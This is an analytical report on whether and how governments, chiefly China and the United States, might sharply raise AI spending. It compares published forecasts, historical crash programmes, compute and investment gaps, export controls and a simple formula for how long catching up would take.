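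In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a 200 billion euro plan that it presented as a matter of competitiveness and independence from foreign technology. Private companies had pledged 150 billion of the total. The public part includes a 20 billion euro fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Union first had to change its rules on joint supercomputers, which took until early 2026, and by then American companies were operating data centres of that size.

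### Which explanation fits best

The explanation that governments fund more research once they see AI pay off fits this record worst. The United States earned the most from AI, yet it let its research budget level off, and its president then proposed cutting it. American officials did respond to the profits, but by asking for a share of them, which is almost the opposite of a subsidy.

The threat from rival countries helps explain what governments buy. The United States and Japan, like China, put most of their money into chips, and both had started doing so before ChatGPT was released. But American officials asked for less research money even as they constantly warned about China. They relied on cheaper measures, such as export controls, and on companies already ahead.

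Ability to pay explains little of the difference between countries. Japan has one of the largest programmes even though its public debt is more than twice its annual output. Ability to pay explains more about the European Union, because the Commission controls a budget of only about 1 percent of the region's output and has to rely on member states and companies.

The explanation that fits best is that governments spent heavily when they feared dependence on foreigners and private investors at home were not solving the problem. American investors paid for models but not for enough chip factories, so Washington subsidised the factories. South Korean investors could not match American spending on computing, so the state bought chips. This pattern rests on only a handful of governments, and politics can easily override it, as elections changed the budgets in Washington and Seoul. The state money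 that went into DeepSeek remains an exception.

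## Scenarios of a government crash programme

A crash programme is a centrally run effort with near-unlimited priority, like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had started one for AI by December 2026. Several well-known forecasts nevertheless assume that spending on AI will rise sharply once its value is plain. Each relies on a rule that converts economic gains into spending, and the evidence for these rules is weaker than a reader might infer from the forecasts' detailed numbers.

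### Davidson's wake-up point

The most explicit rule comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), a report on an economic model that Tom Davidson built for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority.

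In the model, AI improves as the largest training run gets more "effective compute", which Davidson calculates by multiplying the quality of the software, the number of computations a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the run. His best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 percent mark, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

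In one scenario, investment follows its old trend until AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks, when the world "wakes up". Annual growth in hardware research then rises from about 4 to 17 percent, and in software research from 20 to 25 percent. Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. The share of those chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. Spending on that run and on hardware research can each rise to about 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1 trillion a year.

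At these rates, hardware research would grow 1.7-fold in three years and software research 2.1-fold, so even after the wake-up, research funding in the model barely approaches a sharp increase. Only the largest training run jumps, growing almost fourfold in the first year, mostly because chips are diverted to it from other uses.

Davidson based the 17 percent partly on American defence and space research after the Second World War. He used a government's response to a military rival to estimate the response to an economic opportunity, and the two may differ greatly. He calls his assumptions about investment "hacky", and he does not separate public from private money.

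Davidson's trigger would also be hard for a government to observe, because it depends on what AI could do if organisations adapted to it, which doesn't appear in any statistics until they do. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion and labour's share at about half, so automating 6 percent of tasks would be worth some $3 trillion a year. The same calculation for China, with an output of about 140 trillion yuan, gives 4.2 trillion yuan, more than three times the size of its AI industry in 2025. China looks far from the trigger by this measure, but could be closer because the industry's size doesn't capture what AI could do.

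One part of the model does link economic gain directly to spending. If AI raises growth from 3 to 7 percent a year and training keeps its share of output, spending on training grows 4 percentage points faster, which is a modest effect. Davidson's results also suggest that money matters less than AI's own contribution to research. In his best-guess case, the step from 20 to 100 percent takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five when AI also automates research.

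### Aschenbrenner's argument that Beijing would wake up

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a Chinese surge was likely. In one of the essays, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he says private companies will keep increasing their investment because each tenfold increase has so far brought in enough revenue to pay for itself. He thinks total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of American output.

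In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner lists what would make the Chinese Communist Party take notice: software engineers losing work to AI, exploding AI revenue, companies worth $10 trillion, trillion-dollar computing clusters and a growing consensus that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, is close. Most of these would be American successes, and they would matter to Beijing mainly as a warning about what falling behind would mean for its national power. He expects "extraordinary efforts" from China but gives no amount or date.

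He thinks such an effort could succeed because China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. He estimated that Huawei's 910B, a 7-nanometre chip, was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent for the same money, a gap that a determined state could overcome by spending more. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, and China had built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American companies' better algorithms might give them the equivalent of a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he thought the companies' security was so weak that China could steal the algorithms. His forecast of Chinese success therefore depends on espionage at least as much as on public spending.

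Aschenbrenner concedes that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might decide that AI threatens the Party and stifle it with regulation. He wouldn't count on either, and wants the United States to assume an all-out Chinese effort. That may be a sensible assumption for planning, but it isn't evidence that such an effort is likely. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

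Aschenbrenner's forecast of private spending has held up well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year. The trillion-dollar cluster is further off. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion in June 2030 if past trends continue. By December 2026, Beijing had responded to the American boom mainly with plans for companies to spend more. This does not refute Aschenbrenner's argument, which has no deadline, but American revenue and investment alone had not set off the effort he expected.

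### The Chinese branch of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* sets dates for the events in its scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by about six months. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips and domestic ones about three years behind the best.

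AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China's leader distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing, but in mid-2026 hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the AI race. He starts to nationalise AI research. Companies must immediately start sharing information, and within a year the best researchers merge into one group under DeepCent. The government also creates a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure offices and housing. Almost half of China's AI compute soon works for the group, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. According to a summary on the scenario's website, the zone has millions of chips and a tenth of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American lab.

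In this scenario, fear of losing the race with the United States prompts the crash programme before AI has done much for China's economy. The state gains most of its computing power by taking control of what companies already own, so the scenario includes no budget for the programme and is a forecast of nationalisation more than of public spending.

| Element | *AI 2027* | Position by December 2026 |
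|---|---|---|
| Decision | Full commitment in mid-2026 | Press reports of a 2 trillion yuan computing plan in June; 4 trillion yuan expected in July, mostly from companies |
| Ownership | Nationalisation begins | DeepSeek's founder holds about 67 percent; state investors have minority stakes |
| Research | Companies share findings, then merge their best teams | Rival companies; tighter control over foreign capital |
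| Location | One zone at Tianwan | A planned network of hubs; DeepSeek plans its own data centre in Inner Mongolia |
| Compute | Almost half pooled, over 80 percent of new chips to the zone | Companies buy their own; the draft plan's 80 percent is for domestic technology |

Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right that Beijing would pay more attention to AI computing around the middle of 2026 but, on the evidence available to outsiders, wrong about the form its response would take. The state spread its plans over many sites and left ownership in private hands. DeepSeek's planned data centre would concentrate chips on a smaller scale, but DeepSeek is buying them for itself.

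China's AI development zones are local experiments, very different from a single national effort to overtake OpenAI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes one project by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone. The project tests AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, as an alternative to ever larger language models. The partners announced part of it in May 2021, long before ChatGPT, and its planners want to extend it nationwide.

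AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has not yet graded its Chinese branch. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers only the first year, and finds that AI progress on numerical measures ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If political events were delayed in the same proportion, the nationalisation that the scenario placed about 15 months after publication would begin after 23 months, around March 2027. That it had not happened by December 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks. But revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, so no such delay would be expected if the government responded mainly to AI's earnings.

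Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main writers, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team tried to describe what it thought most likely on high-level matters such as government involvement, but filled in many specifics that it knew were individually improbable. The Tianwan site is presumably one of these specifics, so its absence should not count for much against the scenario. Private ownership of the leading companies matters more, because nationalisation is central to the Chinese branch.

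*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, describes a different Chinese response. China's leaders realise that their chips are bad and put far more effort into building their own lithography machines. This is much closer to what Beijing has done since 2014.

### What war and Sputnik unlocked

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are the usual benchmarks for the scale of a crash programme. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) compares the two with federal energy research.

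| Programme | Total cost in 2008 dollars | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion over 5 years | 1 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Apollo | $98 billion over 14 years | 2.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Energy research after the oil shocks | $118 billion over 35 years | 0.5 percent | Not given here |

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of GDP, but the Manhattan Project took a smaller share of the federal budget. The percentages imply that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP at the peak of the Manhattan Project and about 18 percent at Apollo's. The bomb was a small part of an enormous wartime budget, which the government was already borrowing to fund. American scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and only the government could buy one, so officials had no reason to wait for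 private investors.

Because the country was at peace, it took a different kind of shock to start Apollo. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A rocket that could do this could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, and people everywhere could follow the satellite's radio signal. Congress created the space agency NASA the next year. After a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space in 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, which was simple enough that voters would know whether the government had met it. According to the Congressional Budget Office, total federal R&D spending reached almost 2 percent of GDP in 1964, as the space programme accelerated. That spending had already been rising rapidly through the 1950s, so Sputnik was only part of the cause.

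The energy programme is a better guide to what economic motives can do than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, households could see the cost of depending on foreign oil, yet energy research never took more than a quarter of Apollo's share of the federal budget. One reason may be that a government can declare success when a bomb explodes or an astronaut returns, while a new source of energy must also compete on price. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Manhattan Project and Apollo may be poor models for this reason. AI has military uses, like the bomb, but most of its economic value depends on customers, as with energy.

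ChatGPT was a weaker shock for Beijing than Sputnik was for Washington. It embarrassed China's planners, but it did not show that the United States had a new way to attack China, and Baidu had its own chatbot within four months. A military AI breakthrough that Chinese leaders could not match would be closer to the Sputnik shock.

### What an American programme would buy

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to develop AGI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how large such a programme could be. They assume, rather than predict, that the government starts one, pools private compute and spends at historical peak rates. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, would be about $122 billion a year now. For Apollo they use 0.8 percent, or $244 billion,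 because they count NASA's whole budget.

Berg and Ho start with the larger figure and assume that spending continues at that level for three years, that four-fifths of it buys hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. If all the chips then train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. A second method, which projects Nvidia's sales to American companies, gives hardware spending of about $230 billion a year and 27 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). That would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

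The headline estimate lies between the two, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times that of the largest training run known in mid-2025. A training run of that size would come about two years earlier than on the existing trend.

Supplying the power looks manageable. Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could legally give the project priority. The estimate assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of capacity, so a cluster running at full capacity would need considerably more.

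Under both methods, private American companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as NASA's peak share of GDP would provide. A government project would therefore add relatively little money but much central control. Berg and Ho think that pooling compute alone would bring progress forward by about a year, about half of the total gain. Epoch AI later found that the frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, which supports the view that pooling could help a single project. But other companies use that compute to serve customers and train their own models, so much of the gain would come from crowding them out.

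Berg and Ho also name several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might both prompt the project and stop the supply of chips. Developers usually test a design at several smaller sizes before a giant run, and more money can only partly shorten this testing. A sudden rise in demand would also raise chip prices, an effect their estimate leaves out.

### A Chinese programme in yuan

China's output is about 140 trillion yuan a year. A programme that took 0.4 percent of it, the share of US output that the Manhattan Project took at its peak, would cost about 560 billion yuan (some $83 billion) a year.

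| Yardstick | Yuan per year | A 560 billion yuan programme would equal |
|---|---|---|
| Central government science budget, 2026 | 426 billion | 1.3 times |
| Science spending by all levels of government, 2025 | 1.32 trillion | 42 percent |
| Expected investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 average | 800 billion | 70 percent |
| AI infrastructure spending planned by 13 large Chinese companies, 2026 | 932 billion | 60 percent |
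| The same companies, 2027 | Over 1.2 trillion | Under 47 percent |
| National AI fund, average over its life | Under 5 billion | More than 100 times |

The programme would be far larger than the state's own AI spending. That spending comes to less than 80 billion yuan, counting the national AI fund, the state money that went into DeepSeek in 2026 and a tenth of the central science budget, which is a guess at the share that goes to AI. Raising it to 560 billion would be a sevenfold increase, which would easily count as sharp if it happened within three years. The estimate leaves out the state telecoms operators, whose AI spending is unknown and could make the true increase much smaller.

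The programme would come to a little more than half of what the 13 companies plan to invest in 2026, so it could speed up a private boom but not replace it. Beijing could also direct almost as much, 466 billion yuan a year, without any new spending if it took control of half of those companies' planned investment, much as in *AI 2027*. But companies that lose control of their data centres have less reason to build more.

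China could probably afford the programme. Borrowing the full cost would raise the combined government deficit from 9 to 9.4 percent of GDP. But the programme would cost more than the central government's entire current science budget, so moving money within that budget could not pay for it. Beijing would have to borrow, cut other spending or make state banks and state-owned companies pay, as it has usually done for chips. In peacetime, good sales at AI companies would not be a strong enough reason to do any of these.

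At the 0.8 percent that Berg and Ho use for Apollo, the cost would double to 1.12 trillion yuan a year. That is more than the 13 companies plan to spend in 2026 and close to what they plan to spend in 2027. The state would become the largest investor in China's AI industry, which could change who leads it.

Berg and Ho's first method also gives a rough size for the training run that the smaller programme could pay for. With their prices and other assumptions, $83 billion a year for three years would buy enough hardware for about 4 × 10²⁸ calculations in 100 days. That is a third of their first American figure and about 100 times the largest run known in mid-2025. If Chinese chips were still two to three times worse for the same money, as Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024, the run would shrink to between 1.3 and 2 × 10²⁸ calculations. Both estimates assume that the programme could buy as many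 chips as its budget allowed, which China could not do in 2026.

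## What more money could buy China

The calculations for a Chinese crash programme assumed that China could turn money into chips, but analysts disagree about how far it can. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's study of Chinese AI finance, thinks a shortage of money will probably hold China back more in the long run than a shortage of chips. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers access to advanced hardware the biggest constraint. Scarce chips also cost more, so a chip shortage makes a money shortage worse.

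### How far behind Chinese models are

The smallest published gap between the best American and Chinese models is 2.7 percent. It comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which compared their scores on Arena in March, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Arena is a public website where people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes raise or lower a model's score much as games change a chess player's rating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

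The percentage means little, because the points have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the models would be the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. The 39-point gap is more informative, because under the usual chess formula it means voters would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons. Many of their questions are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, so Arena is a weak test of long programming or research tasks.

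Other analysts measure the gap by how long ago the best American model reached the level of a given Chinese model. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, puts the lag at four months, down from seven at the start of the year. His figure comes from an Epoch AI comparison of open-weight and closed models, so it describes China only to the extent that the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best Chinese models are open-weight. Researchers in both countries estimate an American lead of roughly six months, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

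A lag of four to six months is easier to interpret than 2.7 percent, but it depends on when companies release their models, so a developer that holds back its best system looks further behind than it is. The same lag means a bigger difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. None of these measures shows how many customers a country's companies could serve, which depends much more on chips.

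### Why the spending ratios disagree

Estimates of American AI spending range from less than four times China's to 23 times, mostly because they include different things.

| Measure | China | United States | American multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 (Stanford) | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 |
| All venture capital, first quarter of 2026 (Yap) | $20 billion | $267 billion | 13 |
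| Capex of large technology companies, 2026 (Moody's) | $140 billion | Over $785 billion | About 6 |
| AI infrastructure, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | $139 billion | About $800 billion | About 6 |
| All AI spending, 2026 (China Finance 40 Forum) | $220 billion | $840 billion | 4 |

The Stanford figure covers private investment in AI companies, so it leaves out the guidance funds' $184 billion. Even if the funds had invested all of that since 2015, adding the roughly $20 billion a year would still leave the United States about nine times ahead. A bigger omission is what large companies spend out of their own profits. ByteDance plans capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Moody's in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. That is more than five times the Chinese private investment total for 2025.

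Rhodium Group estimates that China is building data centres at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. That is a better guide than the estimate of about a quarter by a China Finance 40 Forum team, which The Korea Times reported. The team's Chinese total combines $160 billion of capital spending with $60 billion for training and running models. Without the $60 billion, it falls to 19 percent of the American figure, which is within Rhodium Group's range. Part of the $60 billion is probably rent for computing capacity that other Chinese companies had already paid to build, so the total probably counts some money twice. For the major technology companies alone, the team puts China at only an eighth of the American level.

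The ratio was worse two years ago. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* summarises a Chinese commentary by the Jinduan Research Institute, which found that leading Chinese internet companies' capex fell from a sixth of their American rivals' in 2020 to a tenth in 2024. Jinduan left out ByteDance, now one of the biggest spenders, so its figures make the recovery since 2024 look larger than it was.

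Dollar ratios also ignore price differences between countries. Moody's notes that land, construction and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China. Chips, however, cost much more. Sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, have asked almost $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price, according to udn's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*, which relays a New York Times report. This is an asking price on a small market, and the average Chinese buyer pays far less, but it gives an idea of what the last few available chips cost.

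### How much compute each side has

Epoch AI estimates that by June 2026 American companies had acquired computing power equal to about 20 million H100s since 2022. Chinese companies had about 2.6 million, some of it smuggled, so the American stock was 7.7 times as large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an earlier Epoch AI figure, also 20 million, for leading chips worldwide and puts China's share at about an eighth, including capacity that Chinese companies rented abroad.

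Chinese companies have obtained compute by buying foreign chips legally, smuggling them in, using domestic chips and renting data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records are further evidence of large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

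The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented foreign data centres supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips supplied 22 percent. If Epoch AI's figure of 2.6 million covers only the chips that Chinese companies own, renting would have raised their usable total to about 3.4 million and cut the American advantage from 7.7 times to just under six times.

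China is much closer to the United States in data-centre power capacity than in chips, so paying for more buildings would not do much. Moody's cites International Energy Agency figures that put American capacity at 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and China's at 28. Those totals include data centres that run ordinary websites and store company records, and older or weaker chips do fewer calculations with the same power.

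### The November 2026 rules

A rule meant to close off the rented capacity, issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model.

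The rule would be easy to avoid if it covered each building and each new sale separately, so BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control also covers capacity sold through an intermediary and chips already installed in foreign data centres, if their use changes. Data centres that already served Chinese clients above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

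BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms. On 1 December, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) described the same limit and 90-day deadline, and added that the rule covers renting capacity to train models that a supplier then provides to Chinese companies.

The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. It exempts chips used for social media and other commercial purposes, but Alibaba and ByteDance train advanced models alongside their commercial business, and Mint reports that operators in Southeast Asia expect licences to be hard to get. The Malaysian arm of the data-centre operator Damac cancelled a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect. Some operators may sell their capacity to American companies, which would widen the gap by adding to American computing power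 while reducing China's. Others may smuggle the chips into China. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025. Washington plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later.

Nvidia's legal sales stopped in the same week. The Trump administration had begun to consider licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, in January 2026. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of these sales, had just lost his job as the company's chief executive. He got it back 11 days after losing it, so the halt may not last.

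Beijing has also kept chips out. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so these chips would increase China's stock of computing power by almost a quarter. The number looks high, though, because $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each. The rest would have to come from earlier quarters or other sellers. If even half the reported number are waiting, the fastest way for China to add computing power is to let them through customs, which requires no public money.

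China's Commerce Ministry said the American rules broke understandings between Trump and Xi, and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November it nevertheless extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American chipmakers need, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Beijing appears to be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rules. The Institute for Progress had expected rented foreign capacity to reach nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, so China has a lot to lose.

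### The case that money matters more

Rhodium Group reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in 2025. In the first half of 2026, that figure was minus 16 billion yuan. The companies' capital spending relies on profits from shopping and advertising, which depend on Chinese households that are spending cautiously.

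American companies have the same problem. The free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They covered the gap by borrowing $163 billion, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies have not yet turned to the bond market. They rely on bank loans and share sales, so their expansion depends on investor sentiment, which has worsened. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies in Shanghai, fell 43 percent between late July and late November.

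Rhodium Group puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, less than 8 percent of the year's capex. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly ten times as much, which is about 13 percent of American data-centre investment, and other American companies earn money from AI too. Low prices explain part of the difference. By one count that Yap cites, Chinese models handled more than half of the world's token traffic by the summer of 2026 (a token is a word or part of one), but they sell cheaply, and anyone can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer. DeepSeek's founder has acknowledged the consequence, saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

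Yap, whose company EquitiesFirst provides financing and so has an interest in the argument, adds that state-backed funds prefer later-stage start-ups and that state banks are absorbing more bad loans. Young companies therefore have few sources of funding. Developers also pay more for memory, and they pay more for engineers because job postings for AI roles rose about twelvefold in the year to early 2026.

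### The case that chips matter more

Rhodium Group's figures suggest that chip supply limited AI spending more than money did up to 2026. Tencent's capex drifted down in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips, while the big companies still had plenty of cash. AI capex across the 13 companies that Rhodium Group surveyed grew by 33 percent that year. In 2026 SMIC produced more chips, access to the H200 eased, and capex grew by a projected 103 percent even as free cash flow turned negative.

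The Goofish price supports this view, because sellers could not ask eight times the American price for long if buyers had no money. Moody's also expects the large companies on both sides to have enough cash for 12 to 24 months of heavy capex without a material fall in credit quality. Jinduan blames the companies themselves and calls export controls an excuse. It points out that in 2024 Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment, more than twice its capex. Tencent's later spending weakens that explanation, since its capex rose by 176 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, once chips were easier to get.

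Domestic production cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate for 2026, 1 to 2 percent of American output, and says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

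Wright's claim is about the long run, so both sides can be right at different times. Chip supply limited Chinese companies up to 2026, and money would have begun to limit them as that supply improved. The November rules have probably delayed that change, because companies that cannot get chips need less money. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese industry concentrates on efficient models, adoption and robots partly because its access to both large-scale compute and capital is limited.

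### What state money could relieve, and how fast

Beijing could cover the three internet companies' cash shortfall within months, about as long as state companies took to buy into DeepSeek. If the shortfall continued at its early 2026 rate, it would reach 32 billion yuan a year, less than a tenth of the central science budget. But Rhodium Group expects capex to grow by 39 percent in 2027, adding about 360 billion yuan that year. If the companies' own income did not grow, the state would have to lend or give them an amount equal to most of the central science budget.

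| What China lacks | What public money can do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for developers and cloud companies | Buy shares, lend, subsidise computing bills | Months |
| Foreign chips to rent | Very little above the American limit without a licence | Depends on Washington |
| H200s held in Hong Kong | Nothing; Beijing has to let them in | Weeks, if it agrees |
| More chips of the kinds SMIC already makes | Pay for factories, if machines are available | Two to three years |
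| Advanced memory and lithography | Pay for long development programmes | Five to ten years |

State money can also make the chip problem worse. According to Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*, officials told new data centres that receive state funds to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. They decided case by case on projects that were further along. Most data centres take some state funds. A data centre that takes public money may therefore buy Huawei chips instead of the better Nvidia chips it would have bought with private money. The guidance was never a published regulation, so Beijing can relax it quietly.

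### How long catching up would take

A simple formula shows how a surge might change the gap in compute. Let G be the American stock divided by the Chinese one, and let c and u be the yearly growth rates of the Chinese and American stocks, measured as logarithms so that growth compounds smoothly. After t years the Chinese stock has multiplied by e^(ct) and the American one by e^(ut). The two are equal when e^((c − u)t) = G, which gives the number of years to catch up:

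T = ln(G) / (c − u)

If u is as large as c or larger, China never catches up. With G at 7.7, ln(G) is 2.04.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Growth to 2.6 million in six months gives c = 0.52, or about 69 percent a year. This is a rough figure, since c would be 0.74 if China had 1.8 million at the end of 2025 and 0.33 if it had 2.2 million.

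The American rate, u, can be inferred from spending. China spends about 17 percent as much as the United States and owns 13 percent as much compute. If a dollar bought the same compute in both countries, China's stock would grow about 1.34 times as fast as the American one, which puts u at 0.39. If China paid twice as much for each unit of compute, u would be 0.79. China stops gaining on the United States once it pays about a third more per unit. Aschenbrenner's estimate for Huawei's chips makes the higher figure more likely.

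The surge in the next table is the crash programme of 560 billion yuan a year, which would add 60 percent to what the 13 companies plan to spend in 2026.

| | Equal prices, u = 0.39 | China pays double, u = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| No surge, c = 0.52 | 15 to 16 years | Never |
| Surge, all of it buys extra compute, c = 0.84 | About 4.5 years | About 40 years |
| Surge, half of it only raises prices, c = 0.68 | 7 years | Never |
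| Surge, chip supply fixed, c = 0.52 | 15 to 16 years | Never |

The 4.5-year figure is unrealistic as a forecast because it would require Chinese companies to own about 120 million H100-equivalents by then, 46 times their stock in June 2026, and public spending to keep growing as fast as private spending. The results are also very sensitive to small changes in c or u when the two are close. If better enforcement against smuggling cut China's growth rate by a fifth, the most favourable case without a surge would take around 70 years instead of about 15.

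The same formula works for data-centre power. The International Energy Agency expects American capacity to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 and China's to reach 67. That gives c = 0.174 and u = 0.131, so China would catch up about 14 years after 2025. On this forecast, even without a chip problem to solve, China would be slow to close a gap of less than two to one.

### What the formula leaves out

The best Chinese models are only about four to six months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in compute would predict. At the two American growth rates above, American companies had China's current amount of compute 2.6 to 5.2 years ago. Part of the discrepancy arises because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. The rest must come from factors the formula omits.

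Better algorithms let a company train the same model with less compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 export controls Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per language-model project on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. These are correlations, and Chinese developers might have turned to open models anyway because DeepSeek and Alibaba were releasing good ones.

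The formula can include algorithmic progress as extra growth on each side. If both countries' algorithms improve at the same rate, the terms cancel and T stays the same. China gains only if its methods improve faster, or if American discoveries reach Chinese laboratories while Chinese discoveries do not reach American ones. Chinese developers who publish their methods and release their models give up some of that advantage.

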